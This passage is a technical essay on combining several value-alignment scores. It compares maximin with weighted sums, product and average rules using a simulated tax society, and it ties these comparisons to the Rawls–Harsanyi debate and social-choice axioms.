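The choice between the minimum and the weighted sum matters less when the objectives don't conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses worst weighted shortfalls to improve agent harnesses, the software around a language model that lets it act as an agent. It does so for the usual reason that a weighted sum can miss whole regions of Pareto optimal solutions. But on one benchmark, only two harnesses were undominated in the early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives, so any sensible rule would have selected it from the final set. According to *Harmony Harness*, the method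 still guided the search by rejecting changes that improved one objective by sacrificing the other.

### Maximin as a weighted sum with the least favourable weights

The two rules are closely related. A system's lowest score equals the lowest weighted sum that any weights can give it, because putting all the weight on its worst-served value gives the lowest total. Maximin therefore selects the system with the highest weighted sum when a hostile critic chooses the weights after seeing the system.

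Now let the critic go first. The critic announces the weights, and the designer responds with the system that has the highest weighted sum. The designer can't do worse than before, since knowing the weights can only help. In symbols, for any weights and any system x,

lowest score of x ≤ weighted sum of x ≤ highest weighted sum of any system

For any choice of weights, the highest weighted sum is therefore an upper limit on how well the worst-served value can do. Among A, B and C, equal weights give the lowest possible limit, 0.5. The best minimum is 0.4, which is 0.1 below that limit.

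The gap disappears when the set S of attainable score vectors is convex and compact. Convex means that S contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points, and compact means that S is bounded and includes its edges. Under these conditions,

max over S of min {a₁, …, aₘ} = min over weights w of max over S of (w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ)

The best attainable minimum equals the best weighted sum under the weights that make that best sum lowest. This is a case of the minimax theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (2021) explains that, under the theorem, a player with one objective has a fixed strategy that keeps their loss below a certain threshold, however the opponents play. Here the opponent is the critic, who chooses the weights.

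With two values, the plot shows why the equation holds. Let v be the best attainable minimum. No attainable point scores above v on both values, so S does not overlap the region above and to the right of (v, v). Because both regions are convex and do not overlap, a straight line can separate them. The line can't slope upwards, because it would cut through the upper region, which extends without limit, so it is a contour of a weighted sum with non-negative weights. The line passes through (v, v), and no attainable point lies beyond it, so under those weights no system has a weighted sum above v. With more values, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

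The weights that define this line are the *least favourable weights*. With these weights, the maximin system also has the highest weighted sum, possibly tied with others. Any value that scores above the minimum under the maximin system must have a weight of zero, because otherwise the system's weighted sum would exceed v. For example, adding leniency to the tax table puts all the weight on leniency, so the weighted sum ignores equality and fairness.

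These weights depend on which combinations of scores are attainable, so the designer can't know them before solving the problem, and they don't measure how much each value matters. Park and colleagues trained a program to control a simulated traffic light, with the waiting time on each of four roads as a separate objective. More cars arrived from the north and south than from the east and west. The learned weights averaged 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. A designer might have guessed that the busier roads needed more weight, but probably not these figures. If the traffic changed, the weights would probably have to change too, while the instruction to maximise the lowest score could stay the same.

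### When the right weights do not identify the policy

Maximising the weighted sum may not find the maximin policy, even if the designer knows the least favourable weights. Park and colleagues show this with an endlessly repeated problem that has one state and three actions. The first action gives a reward of 3 on the first objective and 0 on the second, the second action gives 0 and 3, and the third gives 1 and 1. Suppose each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a constant reward of 1 adds up to 10. The table gives the totals for four policies and their weighted sums at equal weights.

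| Policy | First objective | Second objective | Minimum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 30 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Always the second action | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Always the third action | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First or second action, by coin toss at each step | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The least favourable weights are 0.5 and 0.5. With these weights, the highest weighted sum is 15, which equals the best attainable minimum. Only the coin-toss policy in the table reaches that minimum. Two other policies have the same weighted sum but leave one objective with nothing, and an ordinary learning program that maximises the weighted sum may return either of them. The weights also rule out the third action, even though always taking it is much better for the worst-served objective than always taking the first or the second.

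The maximin point lies in the middle of a flat edge. Every policy that avoids the third action has a weighted sum of 15, so maximizing the sum gives no reason to prefer one of these policies over another. Qiu and colleagues point out the same problem for two actions with rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of the two has the same sum under equal weights, and under any other weights the sum is highest for a policy that always takes the same action.

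The designer therefore needs a second condition to find the maximin policy. In Park and colleagues' example, this condition requires the two totals to be equal, which leaves only mixtures with totals of 15 and 15. Their own method adds a small reward for randomness, which leads to a policy close to the coin toss.

In a repeated problem like this one, a policy can serve both objectives without being random. Alternating between the first and second actions gets about 15.8 on the first objective and 14.2 on the second, so the minimum is far above the 10 from always taking the third action. A designer who has to choose one tax code and keep it cannot alternate.

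Grand-Clément's two models lead to a worse failure of the same kind. The return under the second model can exceed 1 while the minimum stays at 1, so the least favourable weights put all the weight on the first model. The policy that returns 1 under the first model and 0 under the second then ties for the highest weighted sum, although its minimum is 0 and the best attainable minimum is 1.

### The tax table under every weighting

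With only four systems, it is easy to work out which one wins under each weighting. Let w be the weight on equality, so that fairness has a weight of 1 − w. The maximin system scores 0.74 on both values, so its weighted sum is 0.74 for every w. The sums for its two closest rivals are

product system: 0.88 − 0.17w
equality system: −0.28 + 1.23w

The product system's sum stays above 0.74 until w reaches about 0.824, and the equality system's sum rises above 0.74 once w passes about 0.829. The weighted sum selects the maximin system only when w is between those two values.

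| Weight on equality | System with the highest weighted sum | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.313 | Fairness alone | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.313 to 0.824 | Product of both | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.824 to 0.829 | Minimum of both | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Above 0.829 | Equality alone | 0.95 | −0.28 |

The range is so narrow because the product, maximin and equality systems lie almost on a straight line. Moving from the product system to the maximin system gives up about 4.7 units of fairness for each unit of equality gained, and moving from there to the equality system gives up about 4.9. Only a designer whose rate of exchange falls between these two figures would choose the maximin system. A designer who tried weights in steps of 0.01 would miss it, since a weight of 0.82 selects the product system, which scores 0.88 on fairness, and a weight of 0.83 selects the equality system, which scores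 −0.28.

The table also illustrates the minimax result. The best weighted sum is 0.74 between the two weights and higher everywhere else, so its lowest value equals the best minimum. Without the maximin system, the best weighted sum would have a lowest value of 0.739, at a weight of about 0.829, but the best minimum among the three remaining systems would be 0.71. A lottery between the equality and product systems would close that gap.

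These calculations use scores rounded to two decimal places, and the range of weights that selects the maximin system is narrow enough for the rounding to matter. If the system's unrounded scores were 0.738 on both values, no weights would select it, because the product or the equality system would always have a higher weighted sum. If they were 0.744, it would win at weights between 0.800 and 0.833. Chance variation in the simulation also matters. Each score is an average over 500 runs with ten evaders. If the evaders' outcomes were independent, the maximin system's fairness score would have a standard error of about 0.01, and if its true score were lower by that amount, no weights would select the system.

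The calculation also covers only the four reported systems. Montes and Sierra did not search for the setting of the twelve numbers with the highest weighted sum at a weight such as 0.826, and an unreported setting might beat all four there. Such a search would be useful even to a designer committed to maximin. If the highest weighted sum it found were 0.76, and that were the true maximum, no setting could score above 0.76 on both values, and the published system's minimum would be within 0.02 of the best possible.

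## When maximising the minimum keeps values compatible

Montes and Sierra search for the system with the highest minimum because they want values to be compatible, and they give that word an exact meaning. A set of values is *compatible to degree d*, or d-compatible, under a system x if every alignment score is at least d:

aᵢ(x) ≥ d for every value i

Values that are compatible to degree 0.7 are therefore also compatible to degree 0.6. The system's compatibility degree is the highest d for which the condition holds, which equals the lowest alignment score.

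Compatibility in this sense depends on the system as well as the values. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree −0.28 under the equality system and 0.74 under the maximin system, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are compatible in general. A designer can instead look for the candidate system under which the values are most compatible. This *compatibility-maximising system* is the maximin choice.

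Montes and Sierra introduced d-compatibility in their 2021 paper and left the search for the most compatible system to later work. The paper only compared how each single-value system served the other value. It concluded that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness is fairly good for equality. The claim that pursuing equality harms fairness depends on measuring harm from zero rather than from the score with no policy. Fairness scores −0.59 with no policy, and the equality system improves it by 0.31, which still leaves it negative. A low compatibility degree means that some value is badly served, but not that pursuing another value made it worse.

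### Preserving compatibility

Montes and Sierra say that an aggregation rule *preserves* compatibility under a system if the combined score is at least d whenever the values are d-compatible. This means the combined score must not fall below the lowest alignment score.

They call it trivial that linear combinations do this. For a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to one, it is:

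w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ ≥ w₁d + … + wₘd = d

The last step needs the weights to add up to one, which their remark doesn't mention. Their definition of an aggregation rule requires only that combined scores stay between −1 and +1. Two weights of 0.25 meet that requirement but give the maximin system a combined score of 0.37, half its compatibility degree.

Preservation is an easy test to pass. Scoring each system by its best-served value passes, and so does giving every system a score of 1. The minimum only just passes, since it equals the compatibility degree. Ranking systems by their best-served value would select the equality system, with a score of 0.95. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.9 on equality would select it too. Both rules preserve compatibility under every candidate, yet they select the candidate in the table under which the values are least compatible.

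A preserving rule's score sets only an upper limit on a system's compatibility degree. If the rule gives a system 0.8, the system's compatibility degree is at most 0.8 and may be far lower. A designer who wants assurance about the worst-served value needs a rule whose score never exceeds the lowest alignment, so that a high score guarantees a high compatibility degree.

### The product rule on its own numbers

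Montes and Sierra apply their product rule to the scores at the end of each run and then average the results. They report this average for all four systems and for the society without a policy.

| System, by the target of the search | Compatibility degree | Product score | Preserves compatibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | −0.59 | −0.22 | Yes |
| Equality alone | −0.28 | −0.26 | Yes |
| Fairness alone | 0.60 | 0.56 | No |
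| Product of both | 0.71 | 0.66 | No |
| Minimum of both | 0.74 | 0.56 | No |

Of the four systems that the searches found, the rule preserves compatibility only under the equality system, where the values conflict, because of the signs of the scores. Multiplying a positive score by a number between 0 and 1 lowers it, so the product of two positive scores is below both unless one is exactly 1. Multiplying a negative score by such a number raises it towards zero, so the product of 0.95 and −0.28 is slightly higher than −0.28.

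The failure to preserve compatibility, which Montes and Sierra describe as the downside of an ambitious rule, is closer to an advantage for a designer who worries about neglected values. As long as both scores are at least 0 in every run, the product is never higher than either score, so its average is no higher than either average. A product score of 0.66 therefore guarantees a compatibility degree of at least 0.66, whereas an equal-weights mean of 0.66 can come from scores of 1 and 0.32.

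The main problem with the product rule is that when one score is negative, lowering a positive score raises the product. If fairness stays at −0.28 and equality falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the product rises from −0.27 to −0.14, even though equality is much worse served and fairness is no better served. If equality fell to 0, the product would be 0, the score for neutrality, with fairness still at −0.28. Montes and Sierra's search ended among systems with two positive scores, where this can't happen. With values that conflict more sharply, a search could get stuck improving the product by damaging the better-served value.

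### Averaging first or taking the minimum first

The compatibility degree is the minimum of average scores. A designer could instead take the lowest score in each outcome and average those. Write fᵢ for the grade that a single outcome receives on value i, so that aᵢ is the average of fᵢ over all outcomes. The second target is never higher than the first:

E[ min { f₁, …, fₘ } ] ≤ min { E[f₁], …, E[fₘ] }

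This is true because, for any value j, the lowest grade in each outcome is at most fⱼ. The average of the lowest grades is therefore at most the average of fⱼ, including when j is the value with the lowest average.

The two sides are equal exactly when the same value is lowest, or tied for lowest, in almost every outcome, meaning all outcomes except a set with total probability zero. Suppose the two sides are equal, and let j be the value with the lowest average. The difference between fⱼ and the lowest grade is never negative and averages zero, so it must be zero in almost every outcome. Conversely, if j is lowest or tied for lowest in almost every outcome, fⱼ and the lowest grade have the same average.

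The minimum of the averages can be much higher than the average minimum. A fair coin toss between the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each value an average of 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. The average minimum is 0, because one value gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. A system that always leads to (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4 on both targets, so it ranks below the coin toss on the first and above it on the second.

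The choice of target may matter in the tax society too. Montes and Sierra do not publish scores for single runs, so this rough estimate assumes that equality is the same in every run and that each evader independently has the published chance of ending in the poorest fifth. That chance is 87% under the maximin system and 94% under the product system. The average minimum is then about 0.65 for the maximin system and 0.69 for the product system, which reverses their order. Because there are ten evaders, fairness moves in steps of 0.2. Under the maximin system, it falls to 0.6 or less in nearly four runs out of ten. Runs in which it reaches 0.8 or 1 can't make up for this, because equality is then the lower score and sets the minimum. If all the evaders in a run instead shared the same fate, the estimates would be 0.51 and 0.61, so the product system would still be ahead.

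In multi-objective reinforcement learning, averaging outcomes before applying the rule gives the *scalarised expected return*, and applying the rule to each outcome before averaging gives the *expected scalarised return*. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the scalarised expected return is more common in that field, and the expected scalarised return is more common in the literature on games. The two are equal when the rule is a weighted sum.

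*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning policies from stored data, gives an example like the coin toss. Its rule adds the logarithms of the two totals, which ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying them. An even mixture of two lopsided actions has a product of 25 if the totals are averaged first, but each possible outcome has a product of only 9. A third action has a product of 16 on either calculation. Totals of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4), for example, would give these figures. With those totals, maximin's choice would also depend on whether the averages or the minimums are taken first. The even mixture has the higher minimum of averages, 5 against 4, while the third action has the higher average minimum, 4 against 1.

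The target that suits a designer depends on how often the system runs and who bears the result. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes large numbers of videos a day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. The patient has only one outcome, and good results for other patients don't improve it. A tax code resembles the treatment, since a country experiences only one course of events under it. The rules of an online platform with thousands of separate markets look more like the company's video processing, although fair results elsewhere may not console traders in a market that turned out unfair.

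A high average minimum does not guarantee a good result in every run either. A system that leads to (1, 1) nine times in ten and to (−1, −1) otherwise has an average minimum of 0.8. Maximising the average minimum stops a high score on one value from making up for a low score on another in the same run, but good runs can still make up for bad ones. A designer who can't tolerate one bad run in ten has to take the minimum over outcomes as well as values.

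Mertens and colleagues add a third possibility, applying the rule at every step and adding up the results. This is the strictest of the three when the rule is the minimum. A policy that serves only the first value on odd days and only the second on even days has a minimum of 0 every day, even though both values are served equally well over the month.

They mainly argue that one problem can need several of these timescales at once. In their example, three workers share three tasks with different levels of toxic exposure. Leaving random variation aside, the most skilled worker takes in a dose of 17.5 a day on the worst task. That is below the level, around 25, where the harm from a single day's dose rises steeply. But 30 such days add up to 525, well above 400, where they centre the harm curve for a month's total. The other two workers would take in 28 and 56 a day on the same task, so a schedule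 based only on single-day doses would leave the most skilled worker on it all month.

### Testing whether a floor can be met

The best attainable minimum, d*, also determines whether any candidate can meet a given floor, t, on every value. A candidate meets the floor exactly when its minimum is at least t. So if d* is at least t, the maximin system meets it, and if d* is below t, no candidate does.

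Suppose a regulator demands at least 0.75 on both equality and fairness. If 0.74 really is the best minimum in the tax society, no setting of the twelve numbers can meet that demand, and adjusting the weights of a weighted sum won't help. The designer has to persuade the regulator to lower the floor or drop a value, or find new candidates, perhaps by allowing the authorities to detect more than half of the evaders.

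A search that may miss the best system can confirm only that a floor is attainable. The published maximin system shows that a floor of 0.70 is attainable, but one search's failure to find 0.75 doesn't show that 0.75 is impossible. To show that, the designer needs an upper limit on the floor, such as the highest weighted sum under some choice of weights. The crudest upper limit is the best attainable score on a single value. The published scores of 0.95 for equality and 0.93 for fairness don't provide even this limit, because Montes and Sierra set their searches to stop once a score passed 0.9, so higher scores may exist on both values. The results therefore don't rule out any floor above 0.74.

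A floor very close to 0.74 is also doubtful. The search compared estimates from 500 runs and kept the system with the highest, which favours systems that were lucky. A designer should score the system again on fresh runs before promising that it meets a floor of 0.74.

One later study reports a higher minimum. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, adapted the tax society and found a system that scores 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, which they present as better than Montes and Sierra's results. This doesn't establish that a minimum of 0.80 is attainable in the original society. The published system catches 92% of evaders, although their description of the model caps detection at one half, and its five shares of the common fund add up to 276% instead of 100%. They also drew the number of evaders at random, and their comparison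 gives Montes and Sierra's equality system a fairness score of 0 instead of −0.28.

If the floors differ, the designer can subtract each value's floor from its score and maximise the lowest margin. Some candidate meets every floor if and only if this maximum is at least zero. With floors of 0.70 for equality and 0.85 for fairness, the product system passes with margins of 0.01 and 0.03. The maximin system misses the fairness floor by 0.11, so a plain maximin search is the wrong way to test whether any system meets both floors.

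The designer must also decide whether the floor applies to averages or to single outcomes. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), a paper on choosing policies when only one run counts, gives a required minimum on each objective as an example of a preference that a weighted sum can't express. It also shows that people with the same non-linear preferences can favour different policies, depending on whether they judge averages or single runs. On the earlier assumptions about the evaders, fairness would fall below 0.5 in about 13% of runs under the maximin system and 2% under the product system, even though average fairness is far above 0.5 under both.

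A designer could combine the two levels by counting how often each value meets its floor and then maximising the lowest of these frequencies. Kim and colleagues propose a general form for such targets, which transforms the scores within each outcome, averages them, and then aggregates the averages. Their method assumes a smooth transformation, so it would need a gradual version of the pass-or-fail count.

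### Maximin and Pareto optimality

Montes and Sierra also say that a system is compatibility-maximising only if no other system has higher alignment with every value at once. This condition is weak Pareto optimality, which is necessary but not sufficient for a maximin choice.

No system can beat a maximin choice on every value, because a system that is better on every value also has a higher minimum. Suppose y beats x on every value, and let j be the value that y serves worst. Then y's minimum is aⱼ(y), its score on j. This is greater than aⱼ(x), which is at least x's minimum. So x is not a maximin choice.

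The tax society shows why this test is not sufficient. None of the four systems beats another on both values, so all four pass when compared with each other, including the equality system, whose minimum is −0.28. The product system is not compatibility-maximising either, because the maximin system has a higher minimum. But the maximin system is better only on equality, and is much worse on fairness. A designer who looked only for alternatives that improve both values would stop at the first system that had none, however badly that system served one of the values.

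A maximin choice also doesn't have to be Pareto optimal in the full sense. Suppose the search had also found a system with 0.74 on equality and 0.80 on fairness. It would have the same minimum as the published maximin system, so maximin would allow either choice, even though the new system is better on fairness and no worse on equality. This can happen only when systems tie for the highest minimum, because any system that dominates a maximin choice has at least as high a minimum and is therefore a maximin choice too. A unique maximin choice is therefore undominated, and if several systems tie, leximin selects one that is undominated.

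Adding the full Pareto condition still would not identify the maximin system. Compatibility requires a comparison across values to determine which is worse served, and Pareto optimality depends only on comparisons within each value.

### How much the separate search gained

Montes and Sierra concede in their conclusion that one could see the compatibility-maximising system as not much of an improvement over the one already found with the product rule. The compatibility degree rises from 0.71 to 0.74, which corresponds to a fall of 0.015 in the Gini index, but fairness falls sharply.

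The concession is fair for this example, but the product rule did well partly by luck. Suppose the rule multiplies average scores between 0 and 1, and let d* again be the best attainable minimum. With two values, the maximin system's product is at least d*², so the highest product is too. Since no score exceeds 1, the system with the highest product can't have a score below that product. The product rule therefore guarantees a compatibility degree of at least d*². Here d* is 0.74, so the guarantee is only 0.55, although the rule happened to reach 0.71.

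With m values, the guarantee is d* to the power m, so it weakens as values are added. With five values and the same d*, it is about 0.22. For example, the product rule would select a system with 1 on four values and 0.23 on the fifth over a system with 0.74 on all five, because their products are 0.23 and 0.222. A separate search for the highest minimum could then gain far more than 0.03.

Other researchers avoid combining the values during the search. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who cite Montes and Sierra, keep a separate learned reward for each value. Riad and colleagues treat each value as a separate objective and use evolutionary algorithms to assemble a set of systems that do not dominate one another. In an earlier version of their paper, they hypothesised that this would allow compatible and incompatible values to be optimised together, with equal priority for every group's values.

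A list of undominated systems is useful because it shows how much of one value must be given up to gain more of another, but the designer can still adopt only one system. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a critique of attempts to fix an AI system's values in advance, objects that producing such a list only postpones the comparison between conflicting values. It argues that the system still needs an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision when a choice has to be made. The objection also applies to maximin, which does not require deciding how much of one value is worth a given amount of another, but does require a judgement about which value is worse served.

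Riad and colleagues leave the final choice to a vote among the simulated citizens. Each citizen picks one norm at random as a priority and votes for the system with the highest settings for that norm, so votes depend on tax rates and fines rather than on how well each system serves the values. In a version with five values, the poorest group's value was to pay as little tax as possible. The winning system taxes that group at 71%, the highest rate of the five, and scores 0.29 on the group's value.

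## Worst case or average: the arguments from social choice

A designer who could find exactly which system has the highest minimum and which has the highest average would still need a reason to prefer the first. Social choice theorists have argued about this choice since the 1950s, but with people in place of values. Some ask what principle a rational person would choose for a society without knowing their own place in it. Others start from conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and work out which rules meet them.

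### Rawls's case for the worst-off

In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines people who must agree on principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own talents, beliefs or social position, and they have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any particular position. Each wants as large a share as possible of *primary goods*, the all-purpose means that people need whatever their aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists these as rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

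Rawls argues that these people would start from an equal division, since nobody has reason to expect more or accept less. They would then allow inequalities that improve everyone's position. Because the starting point is equality, those who gain least effectively have a veto. The result is the *difference principle*, which allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Suppose an equal division gives two groups 5 units of income each, a scheme that rewards training gives them 7 and 12, and a more unequal scheme gives them 6 and 20. The difference principle selects 7 and 12, although 6 and 20 add up to more.

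Someone who chose by maximin behind the veil would select the same scheme. Rawls calls maximin an unusual rule and does not claim that it is sensible for most decisions. He gives three conditions that make it plausible: the person has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He holds that choosing principles for a whole society meets all three to a high degree. People's basic liberties depend on the choice, and they cannot renegotiate if it turns out badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role and relied on the other two conditions. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also insists that maximin as a standard of equity is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty,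 and that the case for the standard does not depend on the rule.

In the tax society, these conditions support maximin against some alternatives but not others. A designer might well find the equality system intolerable, since it scores −0.28 on fairness. But the product system's lowest score is only 0.03 below the best minimum, and its extra 0.14 of fairness has some value, so a designer could accept Rawls's account of when to be cautious and still choose it.

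### Harsanyi's case for the average

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, keeps the veil but changes the decision rule. The person behind it assumes an equal chance of taking each of the n places in society and maximises expected utility:

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

This is the average utility, so the person chooses the society with the highest average. If utility equals income in the example and the groups are the same size, the person chooses the scheme with 6 and 20.

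Rawls objects to using probabilities that have no evidence behind them. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using them. Suppose someone can have either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the bet on a win means treating a win as at least 50% likely. Similarly, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that. The comparison is loose, because the least favourable weights that turn maximin into a weighted sum can be spread over several positions and depend on the available options. Even so, defenders of maximin have to explain why the worst position deserves so much weight.

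Harsanyi had reached a weighted sum by another route in 1955, in a theorem that does not need a veil. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that an impartial observer who judges for society does so too. He also assumed *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer is as well. It follows that the observer's utility W has the form

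W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

If the observer also welcomes any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, all the weights are positive. Making them equal also requires assuming that everyone counts alike and measuring their utilities on a common scale.

By Pareto indifference, W can depend only on each person's expected utility. A coin toss between two societies gives each person an expected utility halfway between their utilities in the two. Because the observer also maximises expected utility, W for the coin toss must be halfway between its values for the two societies. The same averaging, weighted by probability, holds for every other lottery, so W must be a linear function of people's utilities.

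Maximin must reject one of these assumptions, as the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows. An observer who takes the minimum of the two people's expected utilities values the toss at 0.5 and each outcome at 0, but no one who maximises expected utility can value a coin toss above both of its outcomes. An observer who averages the minimums of the two outcomes values the toss at 0, below a society that gives both people 0.5 for certain. Both people are indifferent between those two options, so this observer violates Pareto indifference.

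In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond defended the preference for tossing a coin when only one of two people can have a benefit. The toss gives each a fair chance, which seems better than simply handing the benefit to one of them. Harsanyi's observer sees no difference between the two if both people count equally.

Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about what the utilities measure. Rawls objects that Harsanyi's utilities reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi answers that they show how much people care about things, since someone who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. But choices between gambles alone cannot separate a person's need for money from a taste for risk, and this distinction can change which society has the highest average. If x units of income have a utility of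 −1/x², the two groups' utilities add up to about −0.027 for incomes of 7 and 12 and −0.030 for incomes of 6 and 20, so the scheme that maximin selects now also has the higher average. Rawls notes that with enough aversion to risk, the average principle comes close to the difference principle.

### Trivial gains and large losses

Harsanyi's main objection is that maximin accepts any loss to other people in return for a trivial gain to the worst-off. He begins with a choice between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, where the person must fly to Chicago to take the better job. If death has a utility of −1,000, the dull job 0.3 and the excellent job 1, expected utility favours Chicago as long as the chance of a fatal crash is below about 1 in 1,430. Maximin favours New York however small that chance is. The example counts against maximin as a general rule for decisions,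 but Rawls never proposed it as one.

The examples about distribution are more damaging. In one, society can spend surplus resources on either higher mathematics for an exceptionally gifted person or training for a person with a severe intellectual disability, who would gain little from it. Suppose the gifted person would rise from 0.80 to 1.00, and the disabled person from 0.20 to 0.21. Maximin favors the training. It would also favor a policy that raised one person from 0.20 to 0.21 while 999 others fell from 0.90 to 0.22, a total loss of about 679 for a gain of 0.01.

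The average has the opposite weakness. Suppose 1,000 people are at 0.90, and a policy would raise 999 of them to 0.901 and reduce the other to 0. The total rises by 0.099, so the policy is an improvement under the average principle. Rawls worries about this kind of sacrifice, which is no easier to justify to the person who bears the loss because the average is called impartial.

One of Harsanyi's examples is weaker than he suggests. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But suppose whoever goes without it dies, and each patient's outcome is measured in years left to live. Treating the healthy patient might give (40, 0), and treating the cancer patient (0, 0.5). The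 minimum is 0 in both cases, and leximin gives the drug to the healthy patient. Harsanyi's conclusion requires identifying the worst-off patient before treatment or counting other misfortunes in their lives.

Rawls had anticipated the general objection. He considers the complaint that a billion dollars for the better-off could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny, and compares it to a choice between two rows of payoffs:

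0 and n
1/n and 1

At n = 100, maximin selects the second row because its minimum is 0.01 rather than 0, even though its average is only 0.505 and the first row's is 50. Rawls accepts that choosing the second row becomes irrational at some point, but he replies that real societies do not offer such choices. He argues that equal liberties, open opportunities and competition limit inequality, and that the higher incomes of the better-off cover costs such as training, which benefits everyone.

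The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the second row in the special case where a person needs 1/n to stay alive. The defence works, but the second row also has the higher expected utility once the numbers reflect what is at stake. If ending up with 0 means death and counts as −1,000, the first row averages −450 and the second still averages 0.505. Harsanyi argues more generally that maximin leads to reasonable choices only where it roughly agrees with expected utility.

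Rawls also replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor with two patients. Harsanyi points out that his examples work just as well with several hundred thousand patients or students, and asks how many people it takes before a different principle applies. Harsanyi's argument is stronger, because replacing each person in an example with 100,000 people in the same position changes neither the minimum nor the average.

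Saving for future generations is a question on the largest scale. If technical progress makes later generations richer even without saving, any net saving takes from a poorer generation to give to a richer one, so the difference principle allows none. According to Harsanyi, Rawls recognises this result and avoids it by separately assuming that people behind the veil of ignorance care about their descendants.

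Rawls's claim about which choices societies actually face is more promising, but it is empirical, so a designer has to check it in each case. In the tax society, switching from the product system to the maximin system loses nearly five units of fairness for each unit of equality gained. That trade is much less extreme than giving up a billion dollars to gain a penny, but it is still far from even.

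Harsanyi does think maximin can serve as a practical approximation in studies of income distribution and taxation, because it needs less detailed comparison between people's utilities. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is moral at root and that neither side has simply made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's model expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's utility.

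### The axioms

Axioms locate the disagreement more exactly. Each is a condition on how a rule ranks lists of scores, with one score per person.

*Strong Pareto* requires a list to rank above any list it Pareto dominates. The sum and leximin meet this condition, but plain maximin treats (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.6) as equal.

*Anonymity* means that it makes no difference who has which score, so (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) rank equally.

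*Separability* means that people whose scores are the same under both options don't affect the ranking. Maximin ranks (0.74, 0.74) above (0.71, 0.88), but if a third person scores 0.5 under both, the options tie. Leximin still ranks the first option higher because its second-lowest score is 0.74 instead of 0.71.

*Continuity* rules out sudden reversals. If every list in a sequence ranks below some fixed list, the limit of the sequence can't rank above it. Leximin violates this. It ranks (0.5, 1) above (0.5, 0.6), but if the 0.5 in the first list falls at all, the ranking reverses. Maximin and the sum are both continuous in this sense. Harsanyi accuses maximin of violating continuity in a different sense, which concerns probabilities, because under maximin an outcome can decide the choice however unlikely it is.

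Under the *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*, moving a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the transfer does not reverse their positions. The principle therefore ranks (0.3, 0.7) above (0.2, 0.8), whereas ranking by sum makes them equal.

*Hammond's equity condition* goes much further, because the gain no longer has to match the loss. The new list must be at least as good as the old one whenever the worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses without falling below the other, and nobody else is affected. For example, (0.11, 0.12) must be at least as good as (0.10, 0.90), even though the total falls from 1.00 to 0.23.

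The last row of the table is an invariance condition. It requires the ranking of two lists to stay the same when a constant is added to one person's score in both, so the zero points of the scales do not matter.

| Condition | Equal-weights sum | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No |
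| Pigou–Dalton (strict improvement) | No | No | Yes |
| Hammond's equity condition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zero points do not matter | Yes | No | No |

Maximin fails the strict Pigou–Dalton principle only when the transfer leaves the lowest score unchanged, as when (0.1, 0.4, 0.8) becomes (0.1, 0.5, 0.7).

### What the axioms imply

Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and his equity condition. In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that the equal-weights sum is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and the condition that moving the zero point of any value's scale does not change the ranking. Both results concern rules that rank every possible list of scores consistently and use only the scores.

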